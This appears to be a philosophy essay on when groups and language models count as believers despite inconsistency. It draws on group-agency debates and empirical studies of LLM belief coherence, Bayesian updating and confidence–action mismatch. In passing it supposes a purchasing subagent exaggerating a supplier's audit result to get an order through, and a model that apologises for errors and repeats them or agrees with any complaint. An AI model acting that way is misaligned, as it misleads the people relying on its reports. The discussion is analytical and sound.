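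Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" to mean a stable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. They tested how a persona persists in the open model Qwen 3 32B. They took a conversation in which the model had drifted into describing itself as a conscious being, and altered only the internal states stored from its own earlier turns, without changing the text. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times with the original states and a "language model" all ten times with the altered ones.

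This is good evidence that stored states help maintain the persona, though it comes from a small test on one model. It doesn't show that a change of persona is a change of believer. Beckmann and Butlin themselves mention Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but most people would say he was still the same person. They leave virtual instances, instance-personas and model-personas as serious candidates.

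Contradictions are a particular problem for model-personas. If one user convinces the assistant that an event has happened and another convinces it that the event hasn't, a single believer may hold both p and not-p. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a human being who believes different things at different times. The comparison is imperfect because someone who has changed their mind no longer acts on the old belief, whereas two instances can act on conflicting beliefs at the same moment. Lewis's compartments are a closer match. But Lewis could bring his compartments together by thinking about Princeton, and two instances in separate conversations can't do this unless a person or a shared store connects them.

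### Who believes that S is approved?

The purchasing system does have such a connection. If we treat each of its subagents as a separate virtual instance, none of them contradicts itself, because each believes only the sentence it contributed. Only a believer that includes all three subagents can be inconsistent.

There are good reasons to count the system as that believer. Its subagents work on one task for one company, the coordinating model uses their reports to place or hold a single order, and the company needs one answer about S. Millgram's demand for consistency is worth making in a case like this. Whether the system passes Rovane's test depends on how it operates. If the coordinating model compares the reports and tries to settle any conflict before it orders, the system has something like the commitment she requires, even if it sometimes fails. If the subagents placed orders on their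 own and nothing compared their findings, they would be more like the isolated teams that Groves wanted, and the conflict over S would be a disagreement between them.

In the version with urgent and routine orders, the system has two conflicting beliefs about S, and we can tell which one will guide the next order. If beliefs had to be fully coherent, the system would have no belief about S, and we couldn't explain why its urgent orders go through. But we can explain the conflict this way only while the entries stay apart. Once the coordinating model has the audit report, the approval rule and the vendor list in the same context, separation can't explain why it acts on one and ignores another. If its orders from S then follow no pattern that a short table could describe, the system has no belief about whether S is approved.

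## Groups that contradict themselves but accept correction

Before denying that the system has a belief about S, Pettit would want to know how it responds when someone points out the conflict. He thinks a system that can reason may count as an agent despite behaving inconsistently, provided that others can show it the inconsistency, and that it accepts the standard it has broken and can criticise itself for breaking it. He thinks systems that can't reason must be consistent by design, because nobody can talk them out of an inconsistency.

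Reasoning, in Pettit's sense, involves beliefs about one's own claims, such as the belief that two of them can't both be true. Suppose a parcel-sorting robot has one rule that sends heavy parcels left and another that sends fragile parcels right. Given a parcel that is both, it keeps swinging back and forth. Showing the robot its two rules wouldn't help, so an engineer has to rewrite them. A warehouse worker with the same instructions would notice the conflict, or at least see it once a colleague explained it, and would ask which rule comes first.

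### The journal that would not give way

Pettit's example, in an essay on weakness of will, is an academic journal whose three editors decide everything by majority vote. They first vote to promise subscribers that the price won't rise for five years. Later they vote to send submissions to outside reviewers and abide by their verdicts. They then have to decide whether to treat technical papers, which are expensive to produce, the same way as other papers.

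If it does, the reviewers may approve a large number of technical papers, and the journal will have to publish them all without raising its price. The three policies don't contradict one another as a matter of logic alone, since the reviewers might happen to reject nearly every technical paper. They conflict because the journal can't afford to take that chance. The editors vote like this:

| | Freeze the price | Abide by external review | Treat technical papers equally |
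|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each editor has a workable plan. A would keep control over what the journal publishes, B would let the price rise, and C would limit the technical papers. But the committee has adopted all three policies because a different pair of members formed each majority, as on the hiking committee.

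Suppose someone points out the problem. The journal has already made its promise to subscribers and its arrangement with reviewers, so the natural remedy is to stop treating technical papers equally. That would require A or B to vote differently, and in Pettit's example neither will. All the editors can see that the journal's policies are inconsistent, but they leave the policies unchanged.

Pettit concludes that the journal is a failing agent and not a mere collection of people. It is like someone who decides to stop smoking and then lights another cigarette. We can call that person weak-willed only because they have a view about smoking and fail to act on it. Unlike three strangers with the same opinions, the editors have something to correct, because they make decisions in the journal's name and accept that its policies should fit together.

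One weakness of this comparison is that the smoker both admits the fault and lights the cigarette. A and B, however, might sincerely admit that the journal is inconsistent and still vote for technical papers without any weakness of will, because each is sticking to a consistent view. Their admission belongs to the journal only if it affects how the journal is run, for instance if the minutes record the conflict and the chair puts it on the next agenda. Rovane holds that rational unity is always a product of effort and will, and a committee that never returned to the problem would be making no effort.

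Correction can also fail when nobody is stubborn. If the chair asked which policy to give up, each editor would presumably name the one they had voted against, so each policy would get one vote.

### When an acknowledgement is empty

If admitting its faults were enough to make the journal an agent, it could contradict itself forever and still be one. An admission has to make some difference to what happens afterwards. It is hard to say how much, just as no particular number of relapses marks the point where a smoker's resolutions stop being sincere. But we can at least check whether it makes any difference.

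The company that runs the purchasing system could do this with an experiment. Suppose 200 suppliers have conflicting records. Staff pick 100 of them at random and tell the coordinating model about those conflicts, but don't mention the other 100. Each time they raise a conflict, the model replies that it was wrong and will hold orders until someone has checked. If the system then orders from 60 suppliers in each group, its acknowledgements are empty. If it orders from 60 of the unmentioned suppliers but only 25 of the mentioned ones, it still fails often, but pointing out a conflict clearly has an effect. An observer who knew which conflicts the staff had raised could then predict the system's orders better than one who didn't, and for an interpretationist this is a good reason to take the acknowledgements seriously.

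Sometimes a model apologises for an error and then repeats it, and what this shows depends on when it repeats the error. If the coordinating model apologises on Monday and orders from S again on Tuesday, the cause may be that each run starts afresh and nobody wrote the correction into the shared store. In that case, the model may have accepted the correction, but the system didn't keep it. If the model places the same order in its next message, with the apology still in its context, a lost correction can't explain the repetition. The apology then looks like only the sort of text that usually follows a complaint.

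It also matters whether the system can tell a good correction from a bad one. Staff could test this by claiming that two compatible records conflict. If the system apologises as readily as it does for a real conflict, it is agreeing with whoever complains rather than applying a standard of consistency. We would think the same of an editor who admitted to a contradiction every time a subscriber wrote an angry letter.

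A model that only apologises therefore doesn't qualify for Pettit's more lenient standard. If engineers have to rewrite its instructions whenever it makes the mistake, the company is treating it like the parcel robot and should hold it to the same stricter standard. The model might still have beliefs, but the evidence for them would have to come from consistent behaviour.

### Members who vote to get their way

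Pettit assumes that a group that corrects itself is responding to a standard of consistency. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) argues that we should instead expect the members to be pursuing the results they want. Moen is criticizing "group-agent realists" such as List and Pettit, who hold that we need to treat some groups as agents in their own right to understand what they do.

In one of his examples, a committee of three decides whether to give a junior academic tenure, a permanent post. All three agree that the candidate should get it if and only if the candidate is good at both research and teaching. Suppose the committee is Ann, Ben and Cleo, and they split as they did over the hiking trip, with Ben doubting the teaching and Cleo the research. A majority then accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects tenure.

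Suppose also that the committee resolves such conflicts by keeping the majority's view on the two conditions and drawing the conclusion from them. If everyone votes sincerely, the candidate gets tenure. Ben doesn't want that, and he can prevent it by voting that the candidate is a poor researcher. He doesn't believe this, but Cleo does, so the two of them form a majority. If he does this, the committee has a consistent set of judgements and rejects tenure, just as it would have under a rule that put the vote on tenure first.

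Moen thinks this is true in general of members who care more about some questions than others. If Ben and Cleo care most about the decision, the candidate doesn't get tenure under either rule. If they care most about the committee's reasons, Moen says the candidate gets tenure under either rule. He concludes that the members' preferences, not the group's method of correction, control its judgements.

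The second of these claims is less secure. Suppose the committee votes on tenure first and rejects it, so it must also reject at least one of the conditions. If it always rejected only the claim about teaching, it would overrule Cleo on both conditions. She would then have a reason to lie, because by voting for tenure against her own opinion she could at least get the committee to accept that the candidate teaches well. But if it always rejected both conditions, Ben and Cleo would each get their way on one of them whether they lied or not, and neither would have a clear reason to lie. The group's method can therefore still affect the result.

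As Moen grants, strategic voting doesn't make a group inconsistent either, and in the tenure case Ben's lie removes a contradiction. The greater danger is that the group will form false beliefs. Moen imagines a political party whose three members have agreed to support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if three claims are true: that emissions cause global warming, that cuts won't harm the economy, and that cuts won't intolerably restrict people's liberty. All three members believe the first claim. One doubts the second, another doubts the third, and both oppose the cuts. To make sure the cuts are blocked, these two vote against all three claims. The party then officially denies that emissions cause global warming, even though all its members believe that they do.

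If the two opponents had known how everyone would vote, one lie about the economy or about liberty would have been enough, and the party could have kept accepting the science. The example works only if they are unsure how the others will vote and so vote against everything to be safe.

In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen uses a similar case to argue that treating groups as agents leads to bad predictions. Someone who treats the party as a believer will wrongly expect it to accept what the evidence plainly supports, while someone who looks at the members and what they want can predict the false vote. He adds that discussion among the members wouldn't solve the problem, because they might still vote against the science in case the others changed their minds or were lying.

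Strategic voting is a good reason not to predict a party's beliefs from the evidence alone, but a much weaker reason to ignore those beliefs once the party has adopted them. Anyone who knows the party's official position can predict that it will oppose a carbon tax, without knowing who lied or why. Moen's cases are invented, so they show that strategic voting can make a prediction wrong, but not how often it does.

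Another case, which Moen takes from Dietrich and List, seems to me to count in the realists' favour.

A group asks one panel of experts whether p is true and another whether p implies q. The first panel accepts p, the second accepts "if p then q", and the group infers q. Yet every panel member rejects q, because each panel disagrees with the other's finding. Anyone who knew that the group had accepted p and "if p then q" would expect it to accept q, whereas an observer who polled the members about q would wrongly predict that the group rejects it. This counts against Moen's claim that the group's behaviour may look inexplicable until we examine its members.

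The purchasing system normally works this way, though Moen regards it as a very special case. One subagent supplies the audit result and another supplies the rule. Together these imply that S is approved, regardless of how either subagent would answer a question about S.

List and Pettit recognise that members may vote strategically. Moen reports a theorem of Dietrich and List's about when this is possible. Suppose the propositions are connected, and the procedure always gives complete and consistent judgements and never responds to a change of votes by moving the opposite way. Then members can manipulate the result unless one member decides everything. List and Pettit therefore suggest fitting the procedure to what the members care about, or changing what they care about, perhaps by building a culture in which people approve of honest voting.

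Moen answers that the first remedy leaves the members' preferences in control. He accepts that the second would put the group in control if members came to value honesty on every question. But members would have to know one another's real opinions and win approval for voting honestly, and they are unlikely to win approval when most members like the result of dishonest voting.

Moen also considers whether individual people have the same problem. His example is Linda, who denies the evidence about emissions because she doesn't want to consume less. She may be misrepresenting what she believes, but Moen sees no smaller agents inside her who know the truth and vote against it. The purchasing system does have parts that produce their own judgements. Whether those parts have competing aims probably depends largely on their instructions. A subagent whose only task is to report audit results has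 no obvious reason to misreport them. But if the company told one subagent to get the cheapest supplies and another to avoid risk, the first might exaggerate S's audit result to get the order through, and Moen's objection would apply.

### Decisions that don't fit the group's reasons

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts that groups act but denies that they are rational in the way individuals are. He thinks impossibility theorems like List and Pettit's show that some of the intentions we ascribe to groups either clash with the group's own beliefs about its reasons or don't come from the members' attitudes by any rule. List and Pettit infer that some don't come from a rule, because they assume that group intentions are rational. Flanagan argues that all group intentions must come from members' attitudes by a rule, so he concludes that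 some of them are not rational.

His argument depends on how we find out what a group intends. We can learn what a prime minister intends from a spokesman, without knowing anything about the prime minister's brain, because the prime minister knows and has told him. A group can't tell its spokesman what it intends, so he can only repeat what various members have said, and none of them knows the group's mind directly, as the prime minister knows their own. We therefore have to work out the group's intention from the members' votes, and we can't do that without knowing the rule for counting them.

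Flanagan's evidence that people tolerate the resulting clashes comes from courts. When most of a court's judges find for one side, people say that the court has done so, even if the judges' published reasons show that the majority's beliefs conflict with the decision. But people do find it problematic to say what a group intends if majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Flanagan therefore suggests a minimal standard for groups, which forbids such cycles but doesn't require a group's decisions to fit its beliefs.

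By this standard, a committee could refuse someone tenure while holding that the candidate meets every condition for it, and nothing would have gone wrong. The candidate would surely disagree, and most committees would feel they owed the candidate an answer, which is the sort of response to criticism Pettit has in mind.

Pettit's account of spokespeople in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014) also suggests a reply. He holds that spokespeople have the authority to settle what the group intends, rather than reporting on a hidden group mind, so they can't excuse themselves later by saying that they misread the group's intentions. When an editor announces that the journal's price won't rise, subscribers learn the journal's policy without knowing who voted for it or how the committee counts votes.

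Flanagan could answer that some rule must give the editor this authority. But he allows that a rule could also require a group to hold a further vote on which of its conflicting judgements to revise, and that the resulting intentions would presumably be rational. He objects that this isn't how we usually decide what a group intends, since judges, for example, take no such vote. His conclusion therefore applies better to groups that leave their contradictions in place than to groups that try to remove them.

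### How later judges read a divided court

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the dispute on the US Supreme Court, whose justices publish their reasons. When those reasons conflict, it is clear which side won the case but much less clear what the decision means as a precedent, a reason for deciding similar cases the same way. In the Tidewater case of 1949, five justices in two camps upheld a law that let residents of Washington, D.C. sue people from Maryland in federal court, but most of the Court rejected each camp's argument. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who dissented, wrote that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Some later courts followed the votes on the separate issues, and others followed the outcome.

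The study examines decisions in which a majority agreed on a reason for the result but not on why that reason held. Some justices derived the reason from one premise and others from a different one, and neither premise had majority support. The study argues that if the Court had a mind of its own, later judges would treat it as having reasoned from a premise to a conclusion and would give both equal authority. If the Court's views were only those of its majorities, the reason most justices accepted would carry more weight than either premise.

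Such cases are rare. An existing list of 146 dilemmas, from decisions made between 1946 and 2010, contained five. A search with OpenAI's o3 model produced 24 candidates, and a check by hand confirmed 15 of them, including four of those five. Adding the fifth made 16 decisions, but the study dropped two recent ones because the citation database didn't yet cover later references to them, which left 14. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5, classified each later reference to the shared reason or to one of the premises as positive, negative or neutral. The study left out the neutral references and compared the average scores within each case.

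In each case, one premise came from the plurality opinion, which announces the Court's decision, and the other came from a concurrence, a separate opinion by justices who agree with the result.

| The majority-backed reason, compared with | the plurality's premise | the concurrence's premise |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it scored higher | 9 | 11 |
| Cases in which it scored lower | 3 | 2 |
| Ties | 2 | 1 |
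| Median difference in score | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| p-value, counting the size of differences | about 0.04 | about 0.01 |
| p-value, counting only their direction | 0.073 | 0.011 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this favourable to the majority-backed reason if there were no difference. Later judges seem to have preferred that reason, but only slightly. If a positive reference scores 1 and a negative one −1, a difference of 0.034 amounts to fewer than two extra positive references in every hundred.

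The comparison with the plurality's premise matters most, because the plurality announces the decision and is the nearest thing the Court has to a spokesperson. But the evidence from this comparison is weaker. In *Shady Grove v. Allstate*, the plurality's premise scored 0.200 higher than the majority-backed reason, a wider gap than any in the other direction. The majority-backed reason scored higher than both premises in only seven of the 14 cases. A joint test of whether it tends to score higher than both gave a p-value of 0.073, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

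The study concludes that later judges trace the Court's views to the majority of its members. On this reading, the discursive dilemma is a problem about which voting rules a court should use, and gives us no reason to believe in group minds.

The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the study doesn't compare these 14 cases with ordinary decisions in which a majority accepted both the premise and the conclusion. Later judges might cite conclusions more favourably than premises in ordinary decisions too, since people often accept a conclusion while doubting the argument for it. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the lack of a majority for the premise.

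A large gap would show that observers don't attribute coherent reasons to every group that makes decisions. This would not refute Pettit's view of the journal, because he would expect confusion about the reasons of a court that takes no further vote when its majorities conflict. Everyone can still tell from the Court's decisions who won, so a group can have a settled view about what to do without having one about why.

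### Whether the members explain everything

Moen and the study of precedent both appeal to simplicity. If facts about the members already explain what a group does, we don't need to add a group mind. Pettit's 2014 paper rejects three versions of the idea that group agents are fictions: that talk of them is metaphorical, that their agency really belongs to some individual or set of individuals, and that a theory of the social world could do without them. He thinks we would miss patterns in a group's behaviour if we looked only at its members, just as we would miss patterns in a person's behaviour if we looked only at neurons. Moen's *Groups as fictional agents* (2023) maintains that analysing groups at the level of individuals undermines this kind of realism.

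The comparison with neurons is too strong for small groups. Nobody can predict a person's next chess move by tracking brain cells, but anyone who knows the journal's three editors can probably predict how they will vote. That person would also do better than someone who knew only the journal's policies. The policies suggest that the committee will stop treating technical papers equally, while the opinions of A and B correctly suggest that it won't. A group that acknowledges a contradiction and leaves it in place is a hard case for realists because facts about its members explain its behaviour so well.

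But suppose A retires and a new editor with no strong opinion about technical papers takes the seat. Facts about A no longer help. The promise to subscribers, the arrangement with the reviewers and the recorded admission that the policies conflict all remain, and they give the new editor a reason to vote with C. If the committee then changes its policy on technical papers, the admission will have had an effect after all. It would be fair to call the admission empty if several editors come and go and the three policies stay the same.

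## Whether a single language model's outputs express stable beliefs

The journal's editors clearly have beliefs of their own, whether or not the journal does. It is less clear that the language models in the purchasing system do. If a model's answer about supplier S changed whenever someone reworded the question, the sentence it wrote in the shared store might not record a belief. There would then be little point in asking how much contradiction the whole store can carry.

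Even a single model may contradict itself, because it learns from texts by many authors. In *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, DebateLab@KIT suggests that a model combines these authors' views much as a committee combines votes. The combination can be inconsistent even if each text is consistent, as happened with Ann, Ben and Cleo. DebateLab@KIT's experiments supported this explanation.

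The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) state an interpretationist criterion that applies to a single model as easily as to a group. A system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it is rational and has them. The criterion includes no threshold for how accurate the predictions must be. But a researcher could apply it by ascribing a belief to a model, using that belief to predict what the model will do, and counting how often the predictions are right.

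### Sixteen answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran an experiment of this kind on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players have secret roles, and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the third, it judges which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result.

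Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient, and the remaining twelve formed four matched sets like this one:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one.
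- Accept or decline a bet that gains four points if the patient is sick and loses one point otherwise.

In all three, switching from "no" to "yes" when the probability reaches 20 per cent gives the best average result.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number, z, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief that, say, the patient is sick. For each yes-or-no prompt, which they label j, they used this equation:

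logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) is the probability that the model answers "yes" to prompt j when the hidden number is z. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so it is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1.39 for 80 per cent and about −1.39 for 20 per cent. The slope, βⱼ, measures how strongly the answer depends on z, and it must be positive so that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The constant, αⱼ, measures how far the model leans towards "yes" on that prompt when z is 50 per cent. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely at a threshold, the value of z whose logit is −αⱼ/βⱼ.

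Here are two invented models that both have a threshold of 20 per cent:

| Degree of belief, z | Chance of "yes" if β = 1 | Chance of "yes" if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 2% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 63% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% | 99.9% |

The model with the steeper slope acts almost as if it were following a rule. If the slope were zero, z would not affect the model's choices, and if α were also zero, it would choose like the machine that tosses a coin.

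The equation must be this rigid because otherwise any behaviour would fit it. Someone could write a model's 13 decisions as ones and zeros after a decimal point, call the number its belief, and "predict" every decision perfectly. That would be as uninformative as giving the coin-tossing machine a thousand compartments.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the slopes and constants from some of the cases and tested them on others. They inferred z from a model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put about 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also explained about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in these models' answers (the R-squared). Weaker models were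 much less predictable, and scores generally rose with capability.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation to two of the three kinds of decision listed above and predicted the third, or fitted it to two domains and predicted the remaining one. Predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but became much worse for weak ones. This is strong evidence for ascribing beliefs to the strongest models, because no one could have made these accurate predictions just by memorising how a model responds to certain prompts.

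### What the fit forgives

Every prompt in the main analysis has its own slope and constant, so a model can depart from its instructions and still fit the equation. If a prompt says to screen patients at 5 per cent and the model consistently uses 20 per cent, the fitted threshold is 20 per cent. Weaker models showed a similar pattern, often needing a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder found that such framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models. They suggest that in the weaker ones a belief may still guide the answers without taking the form of a probability.

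The fit also allows for randomness, some of which comes from the model's own reasoning. A model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning may differ each time. Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases per domain, had two models reason through each case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in answers to the same case came from differences in the written reasoning. Two subagents running on the same model could therefore read the same inspection report and reach different views about supplier S. This gives some support to treating each running instance as a believer, though evidence from one instance usually still helped to predict another.

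A more important limit of the experiment as a test of consistency is that all 16 prompts about a case concern the same event. The experiment doesn't elicit how likely it is that the patient is healthy, or that two patients are both sick. A model could score perfectly while holding all three of the conflicting beliefs about supplier S, as long as its decisions about each of them were steady. Yes-or-no decisions also require only a number that ranks the cases, and that number needn't obey the laws of probability.

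### Denying a claim and its negation

Under the laws of probability, the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether a language model's answers follow this rule, using 160 items. In 100 of them, the model read two sentences and judged whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it judged whether passages from a medical paper support a positive, negative or inconclusive answer. For each of the three possible labels, Li and colleagues asked the model in separate requests whether the label was correct and whether it was not, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

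One study compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. It measured Qwen's probabilities both from how likely Qwen was to begin its reply with "yes" or "no" and by asking Qwen to write the probability as a number.

| | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the two probabilities' sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
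| Pairs with "yes" to both questions | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both questions | 1 | 196 | 10 |

(A probability above one half counts as "yes".)

On the first-word measure, Qwen denied both a claim and its negation in 41 per cent of pairs. If denying a claim means believing its negation, these are explicit contradictions, which even Easwaran's accuracy standard rules out when false beliefs count for more than true ones. Jev did far better on negation, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, when they should add up to 1 because exactly one label is correct.

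A model can fail this test badly and still be easy to predict from a degree of belief. Suppose it says "yes" to "the label is X" only when z is above 0.7, and "yes" to "the label is not X" only when z is below 0.3. When z is between 0.3 and 0.7, it denies both, but anyone who knows z and the two thresholds can predict every answer. In Davidson's terms, this is like measuring rods with two tapes, one of them stretched. The tapes give different lengths for every rod but rank the rods in the same order, so they don't produce the cycle that Davidson's argument needed.

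Qwen's first-word answers fit this description only partly. Nearly all the error was in one direction, since the two probabilities usually added up to less than 1. But the size of the error varied greatly between labels. The average sum was only 0.53 for "entailment" and much closer to 1 for labels such as "contradiction". An observer would need a separate correction for each label, and the belief contributes less to a prediction as the number of corrections grows. Nobody has run Smolin and Wilder's test on this model, so we don't know how well one hidden number would predict its answers.

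The difference between Qwen's two columns suggests that some of the inconsistency comes from how it was measured. Li and colleagues also turned off the model's written reasoning, which probably increased the inconsistency. They cite another study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. A model like that might meet the demand for full coherence, at least on short, obvious questions. But if we denied that Jev had any view about a label because its probabilities added up to 1.06 instead of 1, we would also have to deny that people hold most of their opinions.

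Other failures look more like inferences that a model hasn't made. Suppose half of a country's adults are under 50, and 60 per cent of them support a policy, as do 40 per cent of the rest. Overall support must then be 50 per cent. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* reports that models' estimates widely break this rule, and that combining their estimates for small groups gives better results than asking about the whole population. The models have useful information about the groups but don't reliably use it when asked about the whole population. Cherniak's theory allows for this failure of closure, as it does for the microbiologists who missed penicillin.

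### Changing one's mind

A believer also has to respond to evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives an exact rule for how much its confidence should change. Suppose a model's outputs give a 50 per cent chance that S passed its audit, and rate a certain letter as four times as likely to exist if S passed as if it failed. After the model reads the letter, its estimate should rise to 80 per cent. If it gives 65 per cent instead, its three answers are inconsistent.

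Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared language models' probability updates with Bayes' theorem. As Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) describe the method in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, a model gives initial probabilities for four rival hypotheses and estimates how well each explains the evidence. The method combines these using Bayes' theorem and compares the result with the model's final probabilities. Chen and colleagues call the difference the information processing gap. They tried several ways of having models take in evidence. With some, the models' updates came close to the theorem, while with others they departed from it and seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

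The rule of thumb often did better on the tasks than exact calculation from the models' own estimates. Chen and colleagues infer that those estimates describe the world poorly. If a model badly misjudges how much a letter proves, exact calculation carries that error into its conclusions. This favours Cherniak's view that someone can reason sensibly without being fully consistent. A model with better estimates would presumably gain from exact calculation, so the result doesn't show that inconsistency itself is helpful.

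Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated Bayes' theorem when they answered without reasoning first. Recent models that could reason often calculated the right answer exactly, and stayed consistent over ten or more pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they could also approximate answers to problems that have no exact formula. Many of the failures therefore depend on how much work a model can do before it answers, as we would expect from Cherniak's ranking of inferences by difficulty. But the researchers supplied the starting probabilities for the exact calculations, so those results don't show that models apply the same method to their own opinions.

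A model's consistency may also change over time. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models playing games with hidden information updated their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way at first, but less so as the games went on. Smolin and Wilder studied only one-off decisions, so their results can't show whether the purchasing system's view of S would remain stable over weeks of orders.

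### Saying one thing and betting on another

The studies of probability mostly compare a model's statements with each other. Interpretationists care more about whether its statements match its actions, and the evidence on that conflicts.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open ones. They measured each model's confidence about future events, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate exchange, they told the model the market's probability and asked it to bet up to $100 in line with its beliefs. A model that thinks an event 70 per cent likely should bet on it when the market's probability is 40 per cent and against it when that probability is 80. Even the most consistent model bet on the side its own confidence favoured in no more than 79 per cent of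 cases, and the GPT models bet against their own confidence in most cases. Six of the seven models always chose the right side when the bet was about a fair coin, so the task itself wasn't too hard.

One possible explanation is that the models learned something from the market price, which is absent from the sample prompt that Pal and colleagues give for measuring confidence. A model that would have reported 70 per cent might sensibly reconsider on seeing a market price of 40 per cent. But if it came to agree with the market entirely, it would have no reason to prefer either side of the bet, and we would expect its choices to be erratic. Instead, when Pal and colleagues changed how heavily the models should weigh large losses, the directions of the two sets of bets still had a correlation of around 90 per cent. So something stable other than the models' reported confidence was guiding the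 bets.

This looks like the student in Egan's example who plays expert chess but gives terrible advice. One compartment would guide what the model says about an event, and another would guide how it bets. Smolin and Wilder's data count against that explanation, at least for the models they tested. They added a second hidden number that could affect decisions without affecting the stated probability. If models kept separate beliefs for talking and acting, the second number should have improved the predictions, but it made almost no difference for any of the nine models in any domain. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

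The two studies can both be right because they used different models and tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra is much newer than GPT-4o, and judging a patient from a profile is different from betting against a market. Smolin and Wilder's equation also doesn't penalize a misplaced threshold, whereas Pal and colleagues count every bet on the wrong side as a failure. Still, capability doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. In Pal and colleagues' study, consistency between confidence and action had an average correlation of 0.51 with task performance. Its correlation with calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, was only 0.17, so a model can be good at estimating how likely it is to be right without acting on those estimates.

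Pal and colleagues also told models that they could use a search tool if they were unsure of an answer. Most used it somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some, search use was unrelated to confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly found that when wrong answers carried heavy penalties, models kept answering when they should have declined, even though their stated confidence was a useful guide to when they were wrong. An interpretationist could describe such a model as having reasonable beliefs and a strong inclination to answer. In Smolin and Wilder's equation, the failure to decline would then reflect a large constant, α, rather than a missing belief.

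That description relies on a guess about the model's preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid this guess. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30 per cent chance of having a disease but recommends treatment for only one group, and that group turns out to have the disease more often. The model's decisions must have drawn on information that its stated probability left out. Preferences about treatment could not explain this, because they contain no information about which patients are sick.

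A model that stated random probabilities and chose at random would pass this test, because its choices would contain no information about anyone. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require that a model's choices shift in a regular way as its stated probability rises. In diagnosis tasks from four medical settings, they found that models' decisions revealed more about the patients than their stated probabilities did, though the difference was slight for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder ran a related check using the number they inferred instead of a single stated probability. For highly capable models, the information in the decisions that this number did not capture was less than 5 per cent on their measure.

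These results are a problem for the theory that people believe all and only what they would affirm, because a model's decisions can express something missing from its statements. An interpretationist can accommodate the results by using both statements and decisions as evidence of belief. If a subagent put S's chance of having passed at 30 per cent but kept recommending S for orders that require a pass, an observer should weigh the recommendations as well as the stated probability.

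### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

A speaker can also clash with their own beliefs in a single sentence. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true together. It is absurd because anyone who sincerely asserts the first half presents themselves as believing it, and then denies that they do.

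In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether a speaker called Robin made sense when she sincerely said something like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". They built these sentences from 200 propositions. Overall, the models accepted them less often than ordinary sentences and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Acceptance also depended on whether Robin was asserting the first part herself. When she read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then added her own comment, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points for models that reasoned first and 40 for those that didn't. The same change of setting raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

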